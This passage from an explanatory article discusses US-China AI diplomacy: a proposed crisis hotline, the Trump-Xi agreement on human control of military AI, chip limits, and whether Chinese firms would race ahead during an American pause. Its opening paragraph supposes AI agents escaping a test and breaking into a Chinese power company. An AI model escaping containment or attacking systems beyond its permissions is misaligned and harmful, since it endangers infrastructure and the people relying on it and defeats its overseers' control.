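A hotline could be useful even if it did nothing to slow AI down. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government might mistake the accident for an attack. A quick warning could prevent retaliation, but the US government could give one only if the company had noticed the escape and reported it. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, told the Hong Kong forum that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. The Chinese government would also have to believe the warning, and an attacker could claim that a deliberate operation was an accident.

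The two governments had planned another round of talks for November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is broader than the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it places no limit on what companies develop. Kanchwala reports that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI risks in Shenzhen, and that the status of the talks and the hotline was unclear in early December.

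### Would Chinese companies race ahead whatever Americans did?

American executives often justify building AI by saying that China would continue if they stopped. The evidence suggests only that Chinese companies would probably keep going if American ones paused alone. Wu wants superintelligence, Gao puts development first, and no leading Chinese developer has publicly offered to stop if only Anthropic and OpenAI do.

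It is unclear how far Chinese companies would get during an American pause. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the second-tier H200, and Bessent thinks China's own chip industry is probably many years behind. In November the US Commerce Department also moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to chips in overseas datacentres. Chinese commentators reply that such limits only push their companies to become self-sufficient, according to Asia Times (2026). Both could be right, since a shortage can slow a company for several years while it pays for the factories that will end it. Chinese companies would also have fewer new models to distil during a pause.

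A stronger version of the claim is that China would race ahead even if both countries accepted the same limits and could check each other. Nobody has tested this. Amodei's plan came with restrictions on China alone, so Beijing's rejection doesn't show how it would answer an equal offer. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted only weeks, too short for outsiders to see whether Chinese companies responded. The Chinese government could enforce a limit on its own companies if it wanted to, because it already decides which AI services they may offer to the public.

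Chinese officials could make the same argument about the United States, and reasonably conclude that Americans would race ahead whatever China did. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 19 November Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology. Xi had little to lose by calling for coordination, since China is behind and would gain from a slower American pace.
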